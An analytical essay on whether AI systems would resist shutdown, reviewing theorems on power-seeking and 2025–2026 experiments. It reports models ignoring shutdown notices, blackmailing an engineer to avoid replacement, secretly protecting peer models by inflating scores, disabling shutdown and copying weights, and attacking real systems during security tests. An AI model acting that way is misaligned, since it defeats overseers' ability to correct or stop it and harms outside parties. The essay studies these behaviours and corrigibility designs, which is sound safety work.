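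This calculation doesn't involve fear or a wish to dominate. But "power" here is a technical term for having good options, and an agent could have plenty of it without controlling anybody. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking this kind of power would take power from others. They only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

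### From possible rewards to trained systems

In the small case, three in four is the share of possible rewards for which an optimal agent avoids shutdown. It would be the probability that a real system avoids shutdown only if developers picked rewards at random, which they don't. A developer who wanted the agent to shut down could assign a reward of 10 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, and an optimal agent would always shut down. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and that some rearrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others in practice.

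There is a further gap between the reward used in training and what the finished system pursues. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to address it in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns some goal in training, though not necessarily the intended one. They then consider the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For the agent that learned to collect a coin in a fixed place, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

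They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to states it never visited in training. Since it never visited those states, changing their rewards leaves its past behaviour just as optimal as before, which allows another swapping argument. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can keep returning to some other states, called recurrent states.

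Suppose shutdown has a reward of 8 and a recurrent state has a reward of 2, and that after discounting, the agent's visits to the recurrent state count as three. Going there gives a total of 6, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, going there gives 24 and shutting down gives 2, so the agent avoids shutdown. The same swap turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it, and a sufficiently patient agent has a different swap for each recurrent state it can reach. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is again three-quarters when there are three states.

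Krakovna and Kramar have to assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set to turn this share into a probability. Their other simplifying assumptions include that the agent is patient and that it cannot return from the new situation to a familiar one. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on these theorems, acknowledges that the result replaces one idealisation (optimal behaviour) with another (compatibility with training).

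In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks the random choice is implausible. He imagines someone who finds an unattended pet albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. Nothing in the person's past involved an albino snake, so if every set of values consistent with that past were equally likely, each extra way of behaving badly would make walking away less likely. But people who have learned not to steal apply the lesson to new animals. Thorstad argues that language models also learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

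This is a good reason to reject the three-quarters figure as a forecast, but it does not show that a model will generalise correctly. The coin agent also responded to a general feature of its situation, but the wrong one. How a system responds when it first faces a real shutdown depends on what it learned about shutdowns in training. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but says the theorem provides no evidence about that.

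### From useful to catastrophic

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) divides the argument for takeover into three steps. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that agents would therefore be likely to pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

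Thorstad thinks people often show that power is useful and then write as if they had shown that agents would take it from everyone else. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may not pursue something useful, or may pursue it only within limits. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

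People often fill these gaps by saying that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. To seek power to the point of catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that the amount it could achieve would outweigh that loss. He doubts that ordinary training errors are that large, especially in language models, which understand moral reasons fairly well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why.

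That exchange is weak evidence about behaviour. A model's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can give the answer a decent person would give, and Weckauff and colleagues found that some harmful models describe themselves as aligned. But Thorstad's point about degrees does not depend on the exchange.

He also objects that Turner's theorem supports the wrong part of the argument. People normally bring up resistance to shutdown to explain why a system already trying to take over would be hard to stop. It does not explain why the system would try to take over, since an agent could avoid shutdown for some other purpose, such as saving whales.

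A more damaging objection is that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had seven end states in the small case above, and the other side had three, the best of the ten would lie in Dreamland 70% of the time. Taken at face value, the theorem would then imply that most agents would enter Dreamland, and that developers could remove the danger by offering it to them. More plausibly, an agent would see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

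A defender could answer that differences in what an agent does while running matter for many goals, whereas differences in sheep-counting do not. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals agents will have, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need few such claims.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its rewards. He uses himself as an example, valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him any more likely to turn criminal either.

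The best reply from defenders is that training may favour dangerous goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this could happen. Suppose a system already has a misaligned goal that extends well beyond its immediate task, and understands that its supervisors penalise bad behaviour. It will behave well in training because that serves its goal. The good behaviour earns high reward, which reinforces the goal that produced it. After deployment, the system may seek power more openly.

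This argument gives a reason why real systems might end up with power-seeking goals, which counting rearrangements cannot do. But it starts with a system that has already acquired a broad misaligned goal, and Thorstad is asking for evidence that this will happen. Training would also reinforce good goals, because a system with good goals would earn high reward too. The argument is better at explaining how a bad goal could survive training than how common bad goals would be.

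### Predicting an agent without knowing its goal

Defenders can also say that Thorstad sets too high a standard, since a danger can be serious without being likely. The philosopher Christian Tarsney says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state what is true in instrumental convergence without relying on the reward sums of Markov decision processes.

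In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each strategy gives it a "lottery", a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and that we know almost nothing about what it wants except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. We favour no outcome in advance and rule out no other pattern of preferences.

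If one option offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, such an agent is more likely than not to take it. If the option expands the range in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it. It may even give something up or take some risk to reach that option. Survival offers roughly everything that shutdown does and more, because a system that is still running can usually do nothing, with much the same results as being off, or do something else.

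But real options rarely contain one another, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. His proof holds for three or more outcomes. With three, the agent might choose between the ability to rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, and the ability to raise one outcome's probability to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. The table gives the expected utility of each ability for two kinds of agent.

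| Agent's preferences | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| One outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't say which ability gives it "more power" in a sense that predicts its choice.

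Tarsney thinks the result predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power would help with almost every goal. Convergence may predict very little in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want. He also leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. For example, if friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way.

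The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. His draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, later revised and published in *Philosophical Studies* as "Instrumental Divergence", distinguishes between whether something is useful to have and whether it is wise to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but trying to become one would take more time than the wealth is worth to him. Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

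Gallow then samples an agent's desires at random and asks which choices would be rational given those desires. In a single decision between two acts, each is equally likely to be the rational choice. In more complicated decisions, he finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's current desires, and towards acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. There are ten plans, and only one of them takes the first day's prize. An agent with random preferences that sticks to its plans will therefore wait on the first day nine times in ten.

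This is the same kind of count as in Turner's theorem. Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power in any ordinary sense. For instance, wiping out humanity could leave an agent with fewer choices, because it would have nobody left to interact with.

He also lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome. A system that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize the world's computers. This also affects Tarsney's result. If "switched off" and "still running but doing nothing" count as different outcomes, and the agent may care which one occurs, then staying on no longer offers every lottery that shutdown offers. Tarsney calls his treatment of survival an idealisation, and it is a reasonable one for an agent that cares only about results in the outside world.

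The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. That is no reason to fear Brett unless those are his only choices. Similarly, vast resources would serve almost any goal better than no resources, but few agents will face that choice. Vast resources often serve a goal no better than moderate ones. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

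Sharadin is right about ordinary shoppers, but "as likely" may not be quite true for an agent that maximises the probability of success. Bostrom's machine kept recounting its 32 paperclips because each check made it slightly more certain, and a million dollars might likewise guard against a closed shop or a sudden rise in the price of gum. Whether such a tiny gain is worth the trouble depends on what else the agent values and how much effort it is willing to spend. The objection therefore works against agents that accept "good enough", but is much weaker against maximisers.

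### Most goals and most successful plans

Turner himself has become critical of how people use instrumental convergence. He has argued that trained systems do not try to maximise reward, and *The Veto Variable* cites this as a general warning against drawing conclusions about trained systems from theorems about optimal ones. More recently, he has argued that convergence depends on an AI system's psychology, not only on facts about the world. By psychology he means anything that affects how a system chooses its next action, including its goals, habits and methods of search.

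Turner distinguishes a claim about goals from a claim about plans, which people often confuse. The first, called instrumental convergence, is that most goals would give an AI system reason to do similar things, such as gaining power. The second is that most plans that would succeed at some very hard task are dangerous. In 2023, Rob Bensinger gave the example of picking a random plan from all those that would lead to a working computer emulation of a human brain. He thought that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

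Turner accepts that the world limits which plans can work. If a hallway has a one-way door to apples at one end and a one-way door to bananas at the other, nobody can get both, whatever they want. But the hallway does not determine which door someone goes through. Similarly, which successful plan a system picks depends on how it chooses, and choosing at random is unusual. A system that hated lying, for example, would discard many plans that a ruthless system would use.

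How much this matters depends on the safety tax, which is how much less often a system succeeds if it rejects dangerous plans. If every way of completing a task is dangerous, then attempting the task is dangerous whatever the system is like. If safe plans are easy to find, the danger comes only from how the system chooses. In between, a system that rejects dangerous plans will succeed less often, and the question is whether it would accept that. Turner does not conclude that advanced AI is safe. Training a system very hard for success might produce one that won't accept a lower success rate.

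The theorems also depend on assumptions of this sort. The 2022 extension by Turner and Tadepalli covers some agents that are not perfect optimisers, provided they are "retargetable", meaning that changing which outcomes they favour changes what they do in the right way. A chess engine is retargetable in an everyday sense, because a programmer who told it to lose would get very different moves from the same search. A system that reliably stopped when told to, whatever its task, would not be retargetable away from shutdown.

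### The assumptions that remain

For a goal to lead to shutdown resistance, a system must choose actions at least partly for their expected results, and it must care about results that come after the point when people might switch it off. It must also understand that they might do so and have some way to prevent it. And it must not have enough concern for people's wishes, or a strong enough inhibition, to let them switch it off anyway. Thorstad similarly thinks that a separate shutdown theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley supports fears of catastrophe only if agents care little about human preferences.

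A system with goals would attempt a takeover only if having far more power than it already has would help it achieve them, and if it expected the attempt to be worth the risk. Shulman pointed out in 2010 that few goals would justify a bid for control that was likely to fail.

None of these assumptions is specific to humans. A system could satisfy them all without feeling fear, wanting status or valuing its own existence, so Zador and LeCun cannot dismiss the argument by pointing out that machines have no evolved instincts. People plan ahead, know that they can die and find money useful, but affection, laziness and conscience usually keep them from pursuing any single aim to the end. The dangerous agent lacks these restraints, and in this respect it is less like a person than the critics suppose.

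Language models' resemblance to people may therefore reduce the risk in some ways and increase it in others. A model that learned ambition from human writing could also have learned scruples from it, and the theorems do not show which would have more influence on its behavior.

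## How models have behaved when shutdown or a barrier stood in their way

Since 2025, several research groups have put language models in situations where finishing a task meant ignoring a shutdown notice or crossing a barrier. Some models did so in most trials, but the cause is harder to establish. A model might resist shutdown because of something like a survival drive, or only because someone had told it to finish its work. Small changes in wording have sometimes stopped the behaviour.

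### Arithmetic problems and a shutdown notice

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models had to solve simple maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems.

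Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to accept it. He finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had asked them to finish the problems and shutdown would only interfere. A user message telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

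Developers can also put instructions in the system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and normally carries more authority than the user's messages. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. This is a practical problem because a company would naturally put a rule there if it wanted every copy of a model to follow it. The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%). Thorstad reports 72% for instructions in the user's message, and the position of the instruction may explain much of the difference.

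Thorstad cautions against inferring too much from the study because the models did no significant harm by finishing their sums, the researchers used only one kind of task, and most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from Grok 4. The last point is a fair reason not to generalize to other AI models, but it doesn't reduce the concern about Grok 4 itself.

### Whether clearer instructions are enough

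In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt an earlier version of this experiment to find out why the models resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved when they varied its instructions. Each percentage comes from 1,000 trials.

| Condition | Trials in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
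| Advance warning that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a trial as compliant only if Gemini immediately requested the next problem. Even an attempt to hand in the answers early counted as non-compliance, so the 7% in the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of trials, and their figures can't be compared directly with those of Schlatter and colleagues. Some failures came from confusion, with Gemini doing nothing because it took that to be the way to accept shutdown, so the clearer message included instructions on what to do.

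OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every trial under the last three conditions, in samples of about 500. LeCun had said that Russell's coffee robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and these models behaved that way in the final condition. A system that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests the same cause. When it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was a trick and part of the real puzzle.

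If the trials are independent, perfect compliance in 1,000 of them is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. Researchers also have to find the right wording by trial and error. The two researchers found that the clarified instructions from Schlatter's team worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment is better evidence of accident risk, where unclear instructions cause unintended harm, than of models pursuing their own agenda.

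A reader of the write-up objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. The reader argued that the models recognised that shutdown would stop them from reaching a goal, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and that a clear instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. Developers could not write such an instruction for every harmful step that might help with some task, the reader added. One of the investigators replied that a model may simply notice that a particular shutdown would prevent a particular task, and thought this was enough to explain the results without assuming that training had given the models a general tendency to preserve themselves.

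The two sides largely agree about what the models did. The models' resistance to shutdown, like that of Russell's hypothetical coffee robot, could come simply from reasoning that they can't finish a task if they are switched off. But unlike the robot, the models usually stopped when the instruction was clear enough.

### The blackmail experiment

In the first version of Anthropic's best-known test, Claude Opus 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, according to the company's description, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*.

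In 2025, Lynch and other researchers extended the work to 16 models from several developers. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that some models blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information to competitors, against explicit instructions. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in the deployment of Claude.

Critics argued that the scenario encouraged blackmail. The emails contained little besides a threat, a secret and a deadline, so a model trained to continue text might recognise the plot of a thriller and continue it. Defenders replied that a model that blackmails people whenever it takes a situation for fiction is still undesirable, because it could be mistaken. Models also misbehaved more often when they stated in their reasoning that the situation was real, which is evidence against the idea that they blackmailed only because they recognised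 the test. However, their stated reasoning may not reliably show what they recognised.

The criticism is strongest against using the blackmail rate as a forecast. Researchers built the scenario to find out whether a model would ever resort to blackmail, and found that it would. How often this would happen in an office depends on how often an AI assistant there comes across both a plan to replace it and a secret about the person in charge.

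Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of trials of this test, but that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so. Anthropic attributes the blackmail mainly to pretraining. Its safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which did little to change how the model behaved when it could use tools.

In a statement quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic more specifically blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The evidence for this is less direct. In one experiment, adding documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that good examples can help, as Tice and colleagues also found, but it doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem. IFLScience also reports that Claude was more likely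 to blackmail people when the researchers gave it a fictional name such as "Alex". This fits the theory that models play characters, although the effect was small.

The training experiments also show that a model can pass a test without becoming much safer. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very like the test, the model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the examples also explained the values behind the choice. Examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5.

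### Models that protect other models

Computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). In a fictional company, the first model had to assess the other's work or manage the files containing the other model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts never mentioned protecting it, but documents told the first model about its past dealings with this "peer".

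All seven models in the experiment protected their peers at least some of the time. They inflated scores, disabled shutdown mechanisms or copied weights to another server, and some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would shut down the peer, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

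These are the most striking figures, but the rates varied with the situation. Models protected uncooperative peers too, but less often. Having a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% without one. A later version of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, added Claude Opus 4.5 and found the same general pattern.

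Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause. The possibilities include role-play, patterns copied from training data, safety training that taught models to avoid harm too broadly, and a real preference for preservation. Kahn adds that Anthropic promises in Claude's constitution to try to preserve the weights of retired models, which might suggest to Claude that deleting a model is bad. Song's team had not yet tested whether models would also lie to save a human employee's job. If they would, a general reluctance to cause harm would explain the behavior better than solidarity among machines.

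Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers, in a March 2026 study, traced earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without such language, models almost never schemed to preserve themselves, and companies almost never use such language in real prompts. Song replied that this cannot explain her results, because her prompts had not stressed any goal.

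How realistic the tests were may explain some of the difference. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to scheme. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to be goal-directed or aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal. However, Song's team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied a peer's weights when it ran in software that companies use, though the story about the peer was invented.

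Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found similar behaviour in another invented story. Twelve models each played a research assistant 20 times. The assistant's project was about to remove another model's ability to say it withdrew its consent, and its manager had already overruled its objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those runs. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but most sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

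The researchers searched for a scenario that would produce failures and adjusted it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results do not rank the models fairly. With only 20 runs, a model that never secretly interfered could still have a true interference rate of up to 16%, by the statistical method Lynch and colleagues used for their error bars.

### Break-ins during security tests

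In 2026, models attacked real systems. Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises where a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve secret information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. Anthropic had not turned on the safeguards that normally limit hacking, as is usual in such tests.

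Anthropic's September assessment describes what followed:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
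| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task |

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it no longer accepted that explanation and instead blamed recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let the models continue). Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed without checking that the exercise allowed the attack.

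Several experiments support the case against Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. The researchers then replayed the moment when it committed to publishing the code. With signs that the internet was real, the model said so in about 88% of replays, compared with about 11% without them, but it took the harmful step in roughly 45% either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from doing so.

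Reminders became less effective within a few steps. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the limits of the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the message came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent actions influence it more than an instruction it read a little earlier.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise, and some had tried to stop. The models' statements were not wholly reliable, though. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers told it the answer would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. Its insistence that everything was simulated also misled one of the company's automatic monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when researchers removed the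 model's written reasoning.

Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it thinks removing some training tasks contributed. It had designed these tasks to be impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model for giving up. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without, and released the second because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In another experiment, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat for reward. That version attacked an outside company in 38% of simulated runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did.

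This is a company's account of its own products, though the company has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. A separate incident suggests that the misconfiguration was not the only problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

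Less serious cases have occurred outside security testing. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that proposed a change to a software project. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Rogelberg cites a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems. In 698 of the cases, or about 0.4%, a system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively. That total covers a wide range of behaviour, so it is of little use for estimating how often systems resist shutdown.

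### Comparing the explanations

Researchers have offered four main explanations for these results, and each makes different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival drive | Models resist even when their task is done | Blackmail under threat of replacement | Full compliance after the arithmetic task |
| Task completion | Models resist only while shutdown blocks the task, and push past other barriers too | Arithmetic trials, security incidents | Models gave up their task to protect peers |
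| Role-play | Names, relationships and plots change behaviour | Peer protection, the effect of a fictional name | Resistance in a plain arithmetic test |
| Unclear instructions | Clear instructions remove the behaviour | Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied fully | Blackmail despite explicit prohibitions |

The survival drive has the weakest support. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini accepted shutdown even when warned that they would be wiped and replaced, which is when such a drive should matter most. But in an earlier version of the arithmetic experiment, a warning that the model would never run again increased resistance. This could reflect a mild preference for survival that clear instructions override. It could also be role-play prompted by a warning that resembles film dialogue.

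Trying to complete the task best explains how the models behaved in the arithmetic trials and the break-ins. Omohundro and Russell predicted this kind of behaviour, so evidence against a survival drive is not evidence against their argument. But the models did not behave like single-minded maximisers, because instructions often stopped them and some tried to abandon the task themselves.

Unclear instructions probably contribute to this behaviour rather than explain it on their own. If a model has two orders and it is unclear which comes first, something must still lead it to favour the task. The prompts in the security exercises didn't specify which systems the models could attack, which left room for Opus 4.7's convenient assumption. But clear instructions at the start would not have been enough for Mythos 5 if a reminder lost much of its effect within three steps.

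None of this explains why models protected their peers when nobody had asked them to and doing so meant doing their assigned job badly. Role-play and a learned concern for others are more likely explanations, and both would come from training on human writing or from safety training built on it. Researchers could try to separate the two by removing the story from the test. If a model protected an anonymous file as readily as a trusted colleague, role-play would become less plausible.

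### What older models can show about current ones

The models in the arithmetic experiments date mostly from 2025, and none of these studies tested the newest systems, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. An old result can show that a certain kind of training can produce a behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs now. The current rate may be much higher or lower. In one test, blackmail by Claude models fell from 96% to zero within months.

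Newer models are not always better behaved. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in 21% of runs with the older Opus 4.6 and 82% with Mythos 5. The rate then fell to 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These last two models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

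This problem may get worse as models become better at recognising tests. In 12 of its 20 runs as a research assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model in that study. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show whether this affected its behaviour. Test length also matters. The arithmetic trials reached their shutdown notice after a few steps, whereas the runs that led to the break-ins lasted 10 to 34 hours.

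## Can a system be designed to accept being switched off?

A chess program cannot stop people from unplugging it, but an agent that understands its situation and can send emails or copy files might be able to. The models in the arithmetic trials usually stopped once researchers found the right wording, but wording found by trial and error is a weak guarantee. Some researchers have therefore looked for goals and training methods that would give even a capable agent no reason to interfere with its off switch.

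### What a well-behaved system would do

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues used the word "corrigible" for a system that lets people correct it. Thorstad lists their four conditions: the system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

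Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, requires less of an agent. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Competence is required because an agent that never did anything would meet the other conditions. If developers could not make a useful agent shutdownable, they might build it anyway.

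An agent that accepts shutdown could still do great damage before anyone tells it to stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that being corrigible and benefiting people are logically independent.

### Why a reward for shutting down can backfire

Russell's coffee robot disables its switch because it gets no reward while it is off. Rewarding it for being off could remove that motive, but if the reward is larger than what the robot expects to get by carrying on, it has a reason to bring about its own shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent, designed by other researchers in 2016, whose reward is negative everywhere except in shutdown, where it is zero. This agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. An agent that could not reach its own switch might frighten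 its operators into switching it off.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose taking advantage of this by giving an agent the goal of shutting down and making useful work the means of achieving it. Others have tried to make staying on and shutting down equally attractive. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 7 either way. It has no reason to press the shutdown button or to stop anyone else from pressing it. But if the reward it expects for staying on rises to 8, it will want to stay on, and if that reward falls to 6, it will want to be shut down.

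In 2015 Stuart Armstrong suggested adding a changing correction to the agent's reward so that it always expects the same reward whether or not its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley thinks this approach is somewhat promising, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents would still fail to be shutdownable. An agent that is indifferent to its button also has no reason to repair it if it breaks.

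*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes scoring deference separately from the task. The agent gets +1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for acting without one or switching itself off. If designers also cap the task score, they can give deference enough weight to outweigh it. They could not do this for a coffee robot whose task had no maximum value. They still have to define deference to cover every way of getting round a person.

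### A robot that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues took another approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot tries to do what is best for a particular person, rather than pursue a fixed objective of its own, but it is unsure what is best. It can carry out an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Disabling the off switch is one way of acting without asking.

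Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20. The person knows which is true and stops the robot if the action is bad.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

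The robot does best by deferring to the person, because the person will stop it only when stopping is the better outcome. Unlike the coffee robot, it benefits from having a working off switch, so it needs no extra reward for accepting shutdown.

But if the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, they will sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. The value of deferring becomes 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. An error rate of 10% reduces it to 4.6. Once *e* exceeds about 0.43, the robot does better by switching itself off without asking.

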